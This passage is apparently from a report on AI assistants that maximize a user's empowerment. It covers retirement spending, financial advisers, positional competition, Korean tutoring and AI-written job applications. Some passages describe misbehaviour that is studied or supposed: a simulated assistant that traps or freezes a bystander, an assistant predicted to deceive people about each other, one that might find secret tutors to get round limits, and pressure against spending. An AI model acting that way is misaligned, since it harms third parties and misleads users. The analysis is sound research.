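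Tightwads spend too little for a different reason. They find paying so unpleasant that they spend less than they would like to. Suppose a woman would get 5 more units of enjoyment from a concert than from anything else the money could buy, but paying for the ticket feels like a loss of 6. She stays at home and wishes the next day that she had gone. An assistant that pointed out how many options she would give up by buying the ticket would make paying feel even worse.

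Present bias can lead people to miss things they would enjoy. Suppose a museum visit takes someone 4 units of effort to arrange this week and brings her 5 units of enjoyment next week. With a present-bias factor of 0.7, the enjoyment is worth only 3.5 units to her now, so she does not book. She still intends to book next week, because both the effort and the enjoyment are then in the future, and the factor reduces them to 2.8 and 3.5 units. When next week comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so she puts it off again.

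So the same woman might spend too much on takeaway meals and never get to the museum. Telling her to save would help with the meals, but to get to the museum she needs someone to book the tickets. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would have little reason to book them, just as it would have little reason to plan a holiday.

### Pushing the right people by the right amount

To correct a mistake in saving, an assistant has to push the person in the right direction, by the right amount and only when she needs it. This depends on the difference between what she does and what she would endorse, which empowerment does not measure. An assistant that maximizes empowerment also never favors a purchase that opens no new options.

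As in the coin examples, the assistant would push people with the least money hardest. If a coin stands for $1,000 and people can spend any number of coins at once, a household with $5,000 loses 0.26 bits by spending one coin. A household with $393,000 loses less than 0.004 bits, so the assistant would push the poorer household about 70 times as hard.

Poorer households do fall short more often. In the study by Scholz and colleagues, 30.4% of the tenth with the lowest lifetime earnings were below target, compared with 5.4% of the highest tenth. The assistant would push this poorest group hardest to save, even though about seven in ten of them already had enough by the model's standard. The median target for the lowest tenth was only $2,050, because they could expect Social Security, the public pension, to replace much of their low earnings.

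A general push toward saving can be right even when nobody knows who has present bias. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Beshears and colleagues in which people differ widely in present bias and nobody can observe their changing needs. The best savings system in that model locks away a large part of everyone's wealth until retirement, because people with a strong bias gain so much from it. This is the best argument for a uniform push. But the system's designers weigh people's gains against their losses, and they release the money at retirement so that people can spend it.

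Savings defaults are also crude, since an employer enrolls every new worker at the same rate whether or not she saves too little. At the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, the starting rate was between 2% and 6% of pay, and automatic increases stopped at a ceiling between 6% and 15%. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no such ceiling as long as more money kept giving the worker more options.

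Workers can leave a default by changing a setting, and the low acceptance of yearly increases shows that many do. Being able to leave limits how much the default helps people who save too little, but it also protects people with a good reason to spend. Some who would be better off leaving may still stay through inertia.

An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have a reason to argue with anyone who wanted to leave a savings plan. A worker who lowers her contribution to pay for a holiday has to decide only once, while a user of the assistant might have to justify each holiday to it. People who find it hard to spend would probably give in first.

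## What retirement spending and asset-based advice show

Most people save for retirement so they can spend the money once they stop working. Economists call this spending drawdown. Many retirees spend very little of their savings, perhaps because they have trouble switching from saving to spending. But retirees also have good reasons to hold on to money, so a large balance alone doesn't show why someone kept it.

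Financial advisers may add to any reluctance to spend. Many of them charge a percentage of the savings they manage, so they have a reason to prefer that clients keep the money. An assistant that maximized empowerment would also have a reason to prefer this.

### How slowly savings fall

*Asset Decumulation or Asset Preservation?* (Banerjee, 2018), a study for the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), used a large national survey to follow Americans through their first two decades of retirement. The table shows how far the typical retiree's savings in each group had fallen after 18 years, or 20 years for the richest group. The figures are adjusted for inflation and exclude home values.

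| Retirees | Median fall in savings |
|---|---|
| Started with less than $200,000 | About 25% |
| Started with $200,000 to $500,000 | 27.2% |
| Started with at least $500,000 | 11.8% |
| Had a pension | 4% |
| Had no pension | 34% |

For comparison, a retiree who planned to use up her savings evenly over 25 years would have spent 72% of them after 18 years. About a third of the people in the sample had more money than when they retired.

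Future retirees may behave differently. Retirement Income Journal points out that many people in Banerjee's sample had pensions, which are becoming less common, and that the data left out money still in 401(k) accounts.

Retirees draw on their homes even more reluctantly. Poterba, Venti and Wise (2011), in *The Composition and Drawdown of Wealth in Retirement*, studied couples in their eighties and older between 2004 and 2006. The value they held in their homes fell by 25.6% among couples whose household would break up in the following two years, usually because one of them died, and by 7.1% among the other couples. In another study the paper cites, about 60% of older Americans who died between 1993 and 2004 still owned a home at death.

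*The Drawdown of Personal Retirement Assets* (2011), by the same three economists, found that households aged 60 to 69 withdrew only about 2% of their retirement account balances each year, less than the accounts earned. Withdrawals rose to about 5% after the age at which the law requires them to begin.

Figures like these can exaggerate how much retirees save, because richer people tend to live longer. In 1998, couples who had been in the survey since 1996 had median financial assets of $57,579. Among couples who would still be in the survey in 2000, the 1998 median was $63,605, which was 10% higher simply because couples with less money were more likely to drop out.

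Many people also have little to draw on. Poterba and colleagues found that half of American households aged 65 to 69 had less than $52,000 in financial assets in 2008, including retirement accounts. The puzzle of unspent wealth mainly concerns better-off retirees and homeowners who have little other wealth.

### Reasons to hold on to money

A retiree does not know how long she will live or how much care she will need. Poterba and colleagues report that between 35% and 50% of people who reach 65 will stay in a nursing home at some point, with a 10% to 20% chance of staying more than five years. A nursing home cost about $6,000 a month when they wrote, so five years would have cost $360,000.

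Suppose a woman keeps $360,000 for this purpose. She will most likely die without needing most of it and leave a large balance to her heirs. But the money will have protected her for as long as she lived, as fire insurance protects someone whose house never burns down.

De Nardi, French and Jones tested in 2010 whether medical costs could explain why older people keep so much of their wealth. According to a summary by Poterba and colleagues, people aged 95 to 100 paid an average of $9,227 out of pocket for medical care, with a standard deviation of $19,988, so some paid far more. When De Nardi and her coauthors added this risk to a fairly standard life-cycle model, the best plan was to keep wealth roughly level through much of retirement.

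High medical costs also tend to last. In an older estimate that Poterba and colleagues cite, about 90% of an increase in costs carries over to the following year. At that rate, an illness that adds $10,000 this year would add about $41,000 over five years.

Medical costs explain less about why the richest retirees hold on to their savings. Only one person in twenty paid more than $49,907 for medical care in the last year of life. That is about a tenth of what Banerjee's richest group had at the start, yet that group spent the smallest share of its savings. But a long stay in a nursing home could cost them much more, and wealthier people tend to spend more on their care.

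Some retirees want to leave money to their children. This motive is hard to distinguish from caution, because the same savings can pay for a retiree's care or go to her children if she doesn't need it. In 2011, Ameriks and colleagues used survey questions designed to separate the wish to leave a bequest from the wish to avoid publicly funded care.

A hypothetical question could reveal why someone saves. Suppose an insurer offered to pay for the best private nursing home. A woman who had saved only to stay out of a public one could now spend her money, but a woman who had saved for her children would still keep it.

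When the Society of Actuaries surveyed 804 households, 4% of retirees said they planned to leave their savings untouched for their heirs. Another 24% were keeping the money for emergencies only, and 36% had no set plan but drew on their savings as needed. These answers suggest that people hold on to savings more often out of caution than to leave a bequest, though many probably have both in mind.

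### Tests of reluctance

Habit may also matter. In a passage quoted by the demographic trends blog Demo Memo (2018), Banerjee suggests that people who have saved throughout their working lives find it hard to switch to spending. He adds that many do not know how fast they can safely spend.

How retirees treat their homes does not show whether they are acting out of habit or caution. A cautious widow keeps her house in case she needs the money, and sells it when she does. A widow who hates to see her wealth shrink would also keep her house until she had to sell it.

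Pensions provide a better test. A pension pays out for life, so people who have one are less likely to run out of money and can afford to spend their savings faster. In Banerjee's sample, they spent their savings much more slowly than people without pensions. The typical household's spending was close to its income at every age, which suggests that many retirees live on what comes in.

This result favors habit over fear of outliving one's savings as an explanation, but not decisively. People with pensions had higher incomes and may already have been able to buy what they wanted. They also still had to worry about medical bills.

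In the United States, people above a certain age normally have to withdraw a minimum amount from their retirement accounts each year, but Congress suspended this rule for 2009. In InvestmentNews' *Why the 4% rule may be irrelevant*, Banerjee reports that the withdrawal rate among people aged 72 to 85 then fell by 15 percentage points. He concludes that many had been making withdrawals because the law required them to, not because they needed the money.

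But stock markets had just crashed, so even someone who planned to spend her savings had a reason to wait for prices to recover. People can also withdraw money without spending it, by moving it to another account. And because over 70% of account owners in their mid-seventies normally made withdrawals, most of them apparently continued to do so when they didn't have to.

Australia is a useful comparison because its government protects most older people from poverty. Workers build up savings in a compulsory system called superannuation. According to the Australian Treasury's *Retirement Income Review Final Report* (2020), about 71% of people aged 65 and over also received the Age Pension or another pension payment, which gave most of them an acceptable minimum standard of living.

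Many Australians leave their retirement savings almost untouched. Morningstar's *Five ways the Retirement Review points to new policies* quotes evidence that the review obtained from one large fund, whose members died with 90% of the balance they had at retirement. Some of them must have died soon after retiring, and one fund may not be typical. The review panel partly blamed a misunderstanding. It found that many people believe they should live on the returns from their savings and never touch the capital, as nestegg's *‘Most retirees die with the bulk of their wealth intact’* (2020) reports.

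None of these tests shows that retirees regret what they did. PLANADVISER reports that Lori Lucas of EBRI described focus groups in which people wanted to maintain or increase their savings and accepted a lower standard of living because they did not want to spend. She asked whether this was a problem for them or they were content. Without an answer, a researcher cannot tell hyperopia from a preference for living modestly.

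### Why people spend a pension more easily than savings

Retirees seem to spend regular income much more readily than savings. Blanchett and Finke (2025), in *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, used the same national survey as Banerjee. They estimated that retirees spend about 80% of their lifetime income, such as pensions and Social Security, but only about half of their other available savings.

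Their earlier paper, *Guaranteed Income: A License to Spend*, concerned annuities, which pay an income for life in exchange for a lump sum. Its main result was that retirees whose wealth provides a guaranteed income spend twice as much as those with the same amount in ordinary savings, according to the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *Retirees That Annuitize Income Spend Twice as Much*. In a survey for the paper, nearly 60% of respondents said they would feel more comfortable buying nonessentials with an extra $10,000 of income than with a lump sum of $140,000, the price of an annuity that pays $10,000 (InvestmentNews, *Retirees spend twice as much when they have guaranteed income, research finds*).

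The Alliance represents the annuity industry and published the earlier paper. Its release on the newer study, *Retirees Spend Their Lifetime Income, Rather Than Savings* (2025), describes both researchers as fellows of its research institute. Blanchett also heads retirement research at PGIM DC Solutions, an investment company. Annuity sellers benefit from the results. None of this makes the results wrong, but replication by researchers without such ties would be valuable. Poterba was also a trustee of funds linked to an annuity provider, though public agencies funded his team's study.

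The difference in spending could come from the risk of outliving one's savings rather than from reluctance to spend. Suppose a woman of 65 has $140,000, earns no interest and wants the money to last until she is 95. She can spend $4,667 a year. If she buys the annuity, she can spend $10,000 a year for life, because the insurer takes over that risk. If her savings earned 3% a year, she could spend about $7,100 without the annuity, so buying it would raise her spending by less.

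An assistant that maximized her empowerment would judge the annuity by its effect on the balances she could reach. If we count money in thousands of dollars and assume that she earns no interest and can spend any amount at once, the lump sum lets her reach 141 balances, from $0 to $140,000, which is 7.14 bits. The next table compares this with what she could reach if she bought the annuity and saved every payment.

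| Horizon | Keeps the lump sum | Buys the annuity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.14 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 30 years | 7.14 bits | 8.23 bits |

The assistant would advise against the annuity with the shorter horizon and recommend it with the longer one if she was likely to live that long, but only because the payments could eventually add up to $300,000. It would then have a reason to persuade her to save each payment, although many retirees are drawn to annuities mainly because they feel free to spend the income.

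### Advisers who earn a share of savings

Suppose an adviser manages $500,000 for a client and charges 1% a year, or $5,000. If the client withdraws $100,000 for a long trip, or to buy an annuity from an insurer, the adviser earns $1,000 less each year. That adds up to $20,000 over 20 years, ignoring investment returns.

A broker who earns commissions can have the opposite incentive. At an assumed commission of 5%, the broker would earn $5,000 at once by selling the client the same annuity. The two advisers would therefore have reasons to give her conflicting advice, whatever her health or plans.

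In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar tested whether incentives change what advisers tell people. They trained auditors to pose as clients with different investments and sent them to American advisers. Some held mostly shares in their own employer, which is risky and earned the adviser nothing. Others kept buying funds that had recently done well, a mistake that generates fees. A third group already had a sensible mix of cheap index funds.

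The advisers corrected the first mistake, which was profitable for them, but often encouraged the second. They also tried to move clients from cheap index funds to actively managed funds with higher fees. The study examined investment advice, so it shows that incentives can distort advice, but not that advisers discourage spending.

*Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews many studies from other markets with similar findings. In India, life insurance agents tended to recommend the products that paid them the highest commissions. When India required them to disclose commissions on some products, agents recommended other products instead.

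Some US states hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, which bars them from putting their own interests ahead of their clients'. One study in the review found that annuity buyers in those states earned risk-adjusted returns about 0.25 percentage points higher, and that brokers sold just as many annuities. But advisers under this standard typically charge a percentage of assets, so they still have a reason to prefer that clients keep their savings invested.

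Bad advice can come from mistaken beliefs as well as from incentives. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as their clients did. They traded too much, chose expensive funds and earned equally poor returns, even after leaving the industry, so they seem to have believed the advice they gave.

### How biased advice can still help

Whether advice harms someone depends on what they would have done without it. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Chalmers and Reuter of a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon. Among people who were likely to want an adviser, the study compared those who had one with those who didn't. People with advisers paid higher fees but also took considerably more investment risk, which tends to bring higher returns. Many of those without advisers left their money in the plan's default, a low-risk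 fund that earns little.

The plan later changed the default for new employees to a fund that automatically reduces risk as retirement approaches. This default replaced much of what the advisers did, giving people about the same exposure to the stock market with better returns after fees.

Other studies in the review found that advised investors in the Netherlands spread their money more widely and American brokers helped clients avoid some taxes. When regulators in five Canadian provinces made it harder to sell mutual funds, the share of people with an adviser fell by 3 percentage points from 35%, and fewer people invested in mutual funds.

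Banning commissions can leave some people without financial advice. Britain banned them in 2012, and the number of advisers fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to about 31,000 by January 2014. Australia banned them in 2013 and required advisers to ask clients every two years whether they wanted to continue. Some experienced investors left after seeing clearer information about fees. Less experienced investors, who had probably gained the most from advice, often lost their adviser because they did not answer.

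A retiree who is afraid to spend might benefit a good deal from an adviser who tells her she can afford a trip. An adviser who charges by the hour could say so without losing income. The studies described here measured investments and returns, so they cannot show how often hourly or asset-based advisers encourage clients to spend.

### Australia's attempts to get savings spent

Australia requires retirees to withdraw a minimum amount from their superannuation, which is retirement savings with tax advantages. The finance professor Kevin Davis explains that the rule was meant to stop people from using superannuation to build up wealth for their heirs. When the government extended a temporary reduction in the minimum, he argued that it mainly benefited well-off people, because retirees who needed their savings to live on were already withdrawing more than the minimum.

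A minimum withdrawal gets money out of an account but does not ensure that the retiree enjoys it, because they can move it to a bank and leave it there.

Since July 2022, Australia's retirement income covenant has also legally required the trustees of most superannuation funds to have a strategy for helping members who have retired or will soon retire. The strategy must balance maximizing members' expected retirement income, protecting that income from falling or running out, and giving members flexible access to their money.

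The first two aims are about income, so a fund cannot meet them just by showing that its members have large balances. This addresses the misunderstanding the review panel described. The third aim is closer to empowerment, because it protects what members could do with their money. It can conflict with the other two, since someone who buys an annuity usually gets a more secure income but gives up access to the lump sum.

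The duty applies to trustees and does not oblige any member to spend. A fund that charges a percentage of balances will still earn less when its members use their savings. A strategy designed for large groups may also not suit every member. Poterba and colleagues raise this concern about proposals to convert retirees' savings into annuities automatically, which might help some households but harm others with different needs.

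### How far the parallel with empowerment goes

An adviser who earns 1% of a client's assets and an assistant that maximizes her empowerment both measure success by what she has left. When she pays for a trip, both measures fall, however much she enjoys it. Either could give her good advice while she is saving but might advise her badly once it is time to start spending.

The adviser gains personally from a large balance, but the assistant would not. In this respect the assistant is more like the Canadian advisers who followed their own bad advice. Removing a conflict of interest would not help, because the mistake is in the assistant's goal.

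The two would also pressure different clients. Suppose two clients each want to withdraw $100,000, one from savings of $200,000 and the other from $2 million. The calculation again uses units of $1,000 and assumes each client can spend any amount at once.

| | Client with $200,000 | Client with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's loss of income per year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Client's loss of empowerment | 0.99 bits | 0.07 bits |

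The adviser has the same reason to discourage both of them. The assistant would push the poorer client about 13 times as hard.

An adviser who charges a percentage of assets earns the same fee whether an account is open or permanently frozen, but an assistant that maximizes the client's empowerment would have a reason to keep the account open, because the client cannot use frozen money.

Slow drawdown is also weaker evidence of accumulation bias than it appears, because much of it is sensible protection against a long life and expensive care. An assistant that discouraged a retiree from spending her last savings might therefore be right. But it would give the same advice to a retiree with a secure pension and paid-up care insurance, because its objection to spending does not depend on these risks. Even the 4% rule of thumb that GPT-5.2 seems to have followed accounts for the risk of running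 out of money.

Retirees can avoid an adviser's incentive to discourage spending by paying a flat fee. Changing the fee for an empowerment-maximizing assistant would not change its advice, but a percentage fee could make the advice harder to correct. A company that charged 1% of its customers' savings would earn less if its assistant encouraged them to spend, so it would have little reason to replace an assistant that told them not to.

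## What happens when everyone's assistant does the same

The examples so far have mostly treated one person's options as separate from everyone else's. That is reasonable for an evening at the piano, but not for a promotion that only one person can get. An assistant that helps its user win the promotion lowers a colleague's chances. If the colleague has the same kind of assistant, both people may work much harder for it.

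### Goods that depend on rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to the person who has them depends on how much of them other people have. He compared the competition for them to a crowd standing on tiptoe, where nobody sees better once everyone does it. A chemistry degree is partly a positional good. Students learn chemistry however many others study it, but the more people have the degree, the less it sets any of them apart from other applicants.

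The economist Robert Frank has argued since the 1980s that competition over rank leads people to put too much money and time into positional goods and leave too little for things like leisure and safety, whose value depends less on what others have.

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. Rank mattered least to them for vacation time. These were hypothetical choices by people at one university, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. But if the contrast between income and vacation time holds, an assistant that favors income over vacation time moves people away from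 something they can all have more of at once.

A small example shows how one person's degree can reduce other people's options. Suppose ten people apply for three skilled jobs. Employers prefer applicants with a degree and otherwise choose at random. The degree teaches nothing useful for the job, so its whole value is positional. The last column gives each person's empowerment over whether she gets a job.

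| Who has a degree | Person | Chance of a job | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anyone | 30% | 0.18 |
| One person | The graduate | 100% | 1 |
| One person | Each of the others | 22% | 0.13 |
| All but one | The person without a degree | 0% | 0 |
| Everyone | Anyone | 30% | 0.18 |

Each person's assistant would recommend the degree whatever the other nine do. If all ten follow this advice, each has the same chance as before, and together they have paid for ten degrees. This is an extreme case, because real degrees usually teach something and better-trained people may create new jobs.

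### A contest for one prize

How much people put into such a competition depends on how they count its cost. In a standard economic model, a person's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If she spends *x*, her rival spends *y* and the prize is worth *V*, she can expect to keep

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². When both people put in the same effort, this equals 1/(4*x*), so the extra unit gains her *V*/(4*x*). She stops adding effort when that gain falls to 1, the value of the unit itself, so each person puts in *V*/4. Each wins half the time, so each expects to come out ahead by *V*/2 − *V*/4 = *V*/4.

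Now suppose that half the cost of preparing is course fees and the other half is lost leisure. Leisure adds little to measured empowerment, so each person's assistant might count only half the cost. It would advise its user to continue until *V*/(4*x*) is ½, at a total cost of *V*/2. She still wins only half the time, so her expected net gain is zero.

The next table also covers the case where only one of two colleagues has such an assistant. The two compete for a promotion that each values at 36 days of leisure, and all amounts are in days.

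| Whose assistant counts half the cost | She spends | Colleague spends | She keeps | Colleague keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither's | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Only hers | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If her assistant counts half the cost of effort but her colleague's does not, she wins two times in three. She still ends up slightly worse off, because the extra effort outweighs the gain from better odds. Her colleague's loss is much larger. So both would be wise to ignore such advice, whatever the other does. They might still follow it, because the extra effort is worthwhile by the assistant's figures.

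More competitors make the result worse. If ten people compete for the same promotion and every assistant counts half the cost, each person loses nearly three days on average. If the assistants counted the full cost, each person would come out slightly ahead.

The bias would shrink if the measure counted free hours as options, which requires a horizon that covers those hours and a state that records how she spends them. Suppose she has five free evenings next week and can spend each one at choir or at home. If the state records her choice for each evening, she can reach 32 different weeks, or 5 bits. A course that fills three of the evenings leaves only 4 weeks, or 2 bits, so the assistant would count a loss of 3 bits against enrolling.

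This helps only with commitments she makes in advance. Tonight will pass whether she studies or sings, so studying tonight removes none of her later options. The assistant might object to a course that commits her for a whole term, but suggest the same hours of study one evening at a time.

### Help for one person that harms another

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests in simulation how an assistant that empowers its user affects other people nearby. A user, a bystander and an assistant share small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, but they don't compete, because both can stand on the same goal square and collect the reward. The assistant knows neither person's goal and learns to maximize the user's empowerment.

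In one layout, the assistant pushed a box away from the user and into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another, the assistant was able to freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more and more often.

Yang and colleagues designed these layouts by hand around narrow passages. A later version of the paper, renamed *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used 400 generated layouts. The generator put boxes next to the user and kept other boxes off the bystander's path, so the user needed help and the bystander began with a clear route. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander worse off in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the conditions, compared with 49% to 96% for an assistant that inferred the user's goal.

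An assistant that works for one person and ignores everyone else can harm others however it chooses its actions, not only when it maximizes empowerment. On these grids, goal inference was generally worse for the bystander than empowerment was.

But the simulated bystander had no assistant, and it walked to a goal by a fixed method that did not change in response to the user's assistant. So the study shows that helping one person can harm another, but it does not show a race. That would require at least two assistants, each responding to what the other did for its user.

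### Private tutoring in South Korea

Families can get into a race without AI. In South Korea, many pay for private lessons, often at academies called hagwons, partly to get their child into a sought-after university. Admission depends on how a child ranks against others. According to The Korea Herald's *Elementary students fuel spike in private education spending*, families spent 18.2 trillion won on private education in 2014 and 29.2 trillion won (about $20 billion) in 2024, while the number of students fell by 18%. Spending per student almost doubled, before adjusting for inflation.

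The lessons take up a growing part of family budgets. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Spending on private education jumps 60 percent over past decade* (2026) reports that private education made up 11.5% of monthly spending in 2019 for families with at least two unmarried children, and a record 13.5% in the second quarter of 2025. The share fell to 12.6% in the third quarter, but food was still the only larger expense for these families.

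Yonhap's *韓国の学校外教育費が5年ぶり減少 利用者は増加で格差懸念も* (2026) reports that South Korea's total spending on out-of-school education fell 5.7% in 2025, to 27.5 trillion won, the first fall in five years. The share of students taking lessons fell from 80% to 75.7%. The education ministry partly attributed the drop to after-school care and extra classes in schools, though it said no single cause explained it. Among students who still took lessons, average spending rose at every level of schooling, reaching 793,000 won a month in high school. Some families seem to have stopped paying for lessons while those who continued spent more.

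The fall may not have lasted. The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* reported in November 2026 that private education costs had risen 7.1% among households with unmarried children, while their disposable income had fallen 2.9%.

A state research institute attributes high spending on private lessons to competitive pressure on parents, according to Edaily's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026). It found that parents who worry more about competition tend to buy pricier lessons rather than more hours, and concluded that this reproduces inequality. In 2025, households earning at least 8 million won a month spent about 3.4 times as much per child as those earning less than 3 million, although the ministry says the gap has narrowed since 2021.

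Some of this spending serves purposes other than competing for rank. Working parents use hagwons as afternoon childcare, and over a third of what parents of enrolled elementary students spent in 2024 went on arts and sports. Children also learn things they would value even if nobody ranked them. These figures don't separate positional spending from the rest.

An assistant that maximized a child's empowerment could add to the pressure on her. Lessons might open more courses and careers to her, while a free afternoon would add little to her options. Every other child's assistant would make the same calculation, and the number of places at the best-known universities would not change.

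### Job applications written by AI

Many applicants already use AI to write job applications, so hiring is closer to the case in which everyone has the same assistant. On Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Written applications used to help these employers choose whom to hire.

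*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely applications for coding jobs matched the advertised work on a site where workers bid for jobs. Before language models were widely available, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring an application took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job.

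Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing applications. Employers were hardly affected, because lower wages made up for less able workers. The simulation assumes that written applications become completely useless, which may overstate what has happened.

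A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), examined the effects of a new tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. It compared workers whose membership plans included the tool with workers whose plans did not. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, but this estimate was not robust. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 51.8%. It also fell for letters workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart.

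So users gained little or nothing, while people who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of doing so. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores on the site, which may favor established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they consider this result preliminary.

Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written without it more highly.

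AI can make applications more or less informative. Cowgill and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, estimated that it made employers and startup investors 4% to 9% less accurate at judging candidates, but more accurate in some settings. In their model, the effect depends on whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. If it mainly helps experts express what they know, good and bad candidates become easier to tell apart.

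In the contest, competition increased effort, whereas AI made applications easier to produce. But applicants who can no longer stand out with a letter need another way to stand out. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model in which firms respond by relying more on experience, and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good at the job. An assistant that maximized its user's empowerment would then have more reason to recommend another qualification or a year of unpaid experience. Applicants could end up competing on credentials that take far more time and money than letters, although none of these studies tested for that.

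### Assistants that count other people

One remedy is to have each assistant value other people's empowerment as well as its user's. Yang and colleagues tried a joint objective that adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts. The original assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the assistant learned to increase the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander collected more reward than with the original assistant, but the user collected less (p < 0.001 for both).

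The user's loss makes such an assistant harder to sell, but Yang and colleagues suggest it might be closer to what society as a whole would want.

A joint objective would end the contest between the two colleagues. One of them gets the promotion whatever they do, so an assistant working for both would treat all their effort as waste, even if it counted only half of what they give up. If both put in almost no effort, each would keep almost 18 days' worth of value. But this works only if both have such an assistant. If her assistant held her back and her colleague's did not, she would lose the promotion.

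Adding up empowerment can also favor fixed winners. When none of the ten job applicants has a degree, each has a 30% chance of getting a job, and their empowerment totals 1.77 bits. If three have degrees, those three have full control over whether they get a job, which gives them 1 bit each. The other seven have none, so the total is 3 bits. Three people get the jobs either way, but an assistant that maximized the total would train three applicants and shut out the rest.

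Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least. Their present aggregate is

*P* = −log₂(2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

where *I*₁ is one person's goal-attainment power, *I*₂ is another's, and *ξ* sets how strongly the assistant dislikes inequality. The formula has the same form as the one they use for a single person's power over time, so someone with 0 bits always adds a cost of 1, however much power everyone else has. Among the axioms behind this formula is a requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, as long as it does not reverse their positions.

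The formula protects a person's last bit of power. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0 so that *k* others, who also start with 1 bit each, can gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can outweigh her loss if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. This limit is one other person when *ξ* = 1, three when *ξ* = 2, and seven when *ξ* = 3. An assistant with this objective would therefore have a strong reason not to trap a bystander in a hallway.

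An assistant using Heitzig and Potham's formula would also tend to share resources equally. Suppose it has ten coins to divide between two people, and each coin gives its owner one bit. The two people's bits add up to 10 however the coins are divided, but the formula gives a total penalty of 0.06 for an equal split and just over 1 for giving everything to one person.

The formula helps the ten applicants less. On the paper's measure, someone with a 30% chance of a job scores log₂(1 + 0.3²), or 0.12 bits, if delays do not matter and *ζ*, which sets how much reliability counts, is 2. The table gives the total penalty across all ten people, so the assistant prefers the lower number in each row.

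| *ξ* | Nobody has a degree | Three people have degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 8.42 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 7.08 | 7.19 |

The assistant would still choose three fixed winners unless *ξ* was above about 3.8. A 30% chance adds very little to the measure, so taking that chance away from seven people lowers the score only slightly. A designer who wanted everyone to have a fair chance would need to build in a strong aversion to inequality or use a different measure.

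With either way of adding up power, the assistant would at least not pay for ten degrees that leave everyone's chances unchanged, if the fees reduced what people could do. If the degrees took up only leisure that the measure did not count, the assistant would be indifferent to them.

Heitzig and Potham did not study how people affect one another's power, which is what makes a good positional. They predict, without formal analysis, that their assistant might mislead people about each other when accurate beliefs would lead to a bad result. In the contest, for example, each colleague would spend five days preparing instead of nine if they believed the other would spend only one. Both would keep 13 days' worth instead of 9, but only because the assistant had deceived them. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this by penalizing gaps between what people believe about others and what the assistant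 predicts.

### Limits that apply to everyone

People can also stop a race by agreeing on a limit. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of hockey players who do not wear helmets, although many would vote for a rule requiring them for everyone. If the two colleagues could spend at most four days each on preparation, each would keep 14 days' worth. The limit would work even if both assistants counted only half of the preparation days as a loss, because it would hold whatever they advised.

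South Korea's military government banned most private tutoring in 1980, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Seoul now requires hagwons to close at 10 p.m. National spending on tutoring rose by 60% between 2014 and 2024, while that curfew was in force. It might have risen faster without the curfew, which may also have given children more sleep. But if worried parents buy better lessons instead of more hours, as the state research institute found, a limit on hours leaves much of the competition unrestricted.

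China went further in July 2021, when it barred companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit and banned such classes at weekends and during school holidays. Much of the industry closed. Journalists later reported that some families were hiring private tutors in secret, often at higher prices. If richer families can get around a limit, it may widen their lead over families who obey it.

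An empowerment-maximizing assistant could weaken limits on tutoring. A secret tutor gives a child an option that most of her rivals lack, so her assistant would have a reason to find one unless it took into account the risk of getting caught. A government could require every assistant to follow the same limits, but a family could still find a tutor through friends.
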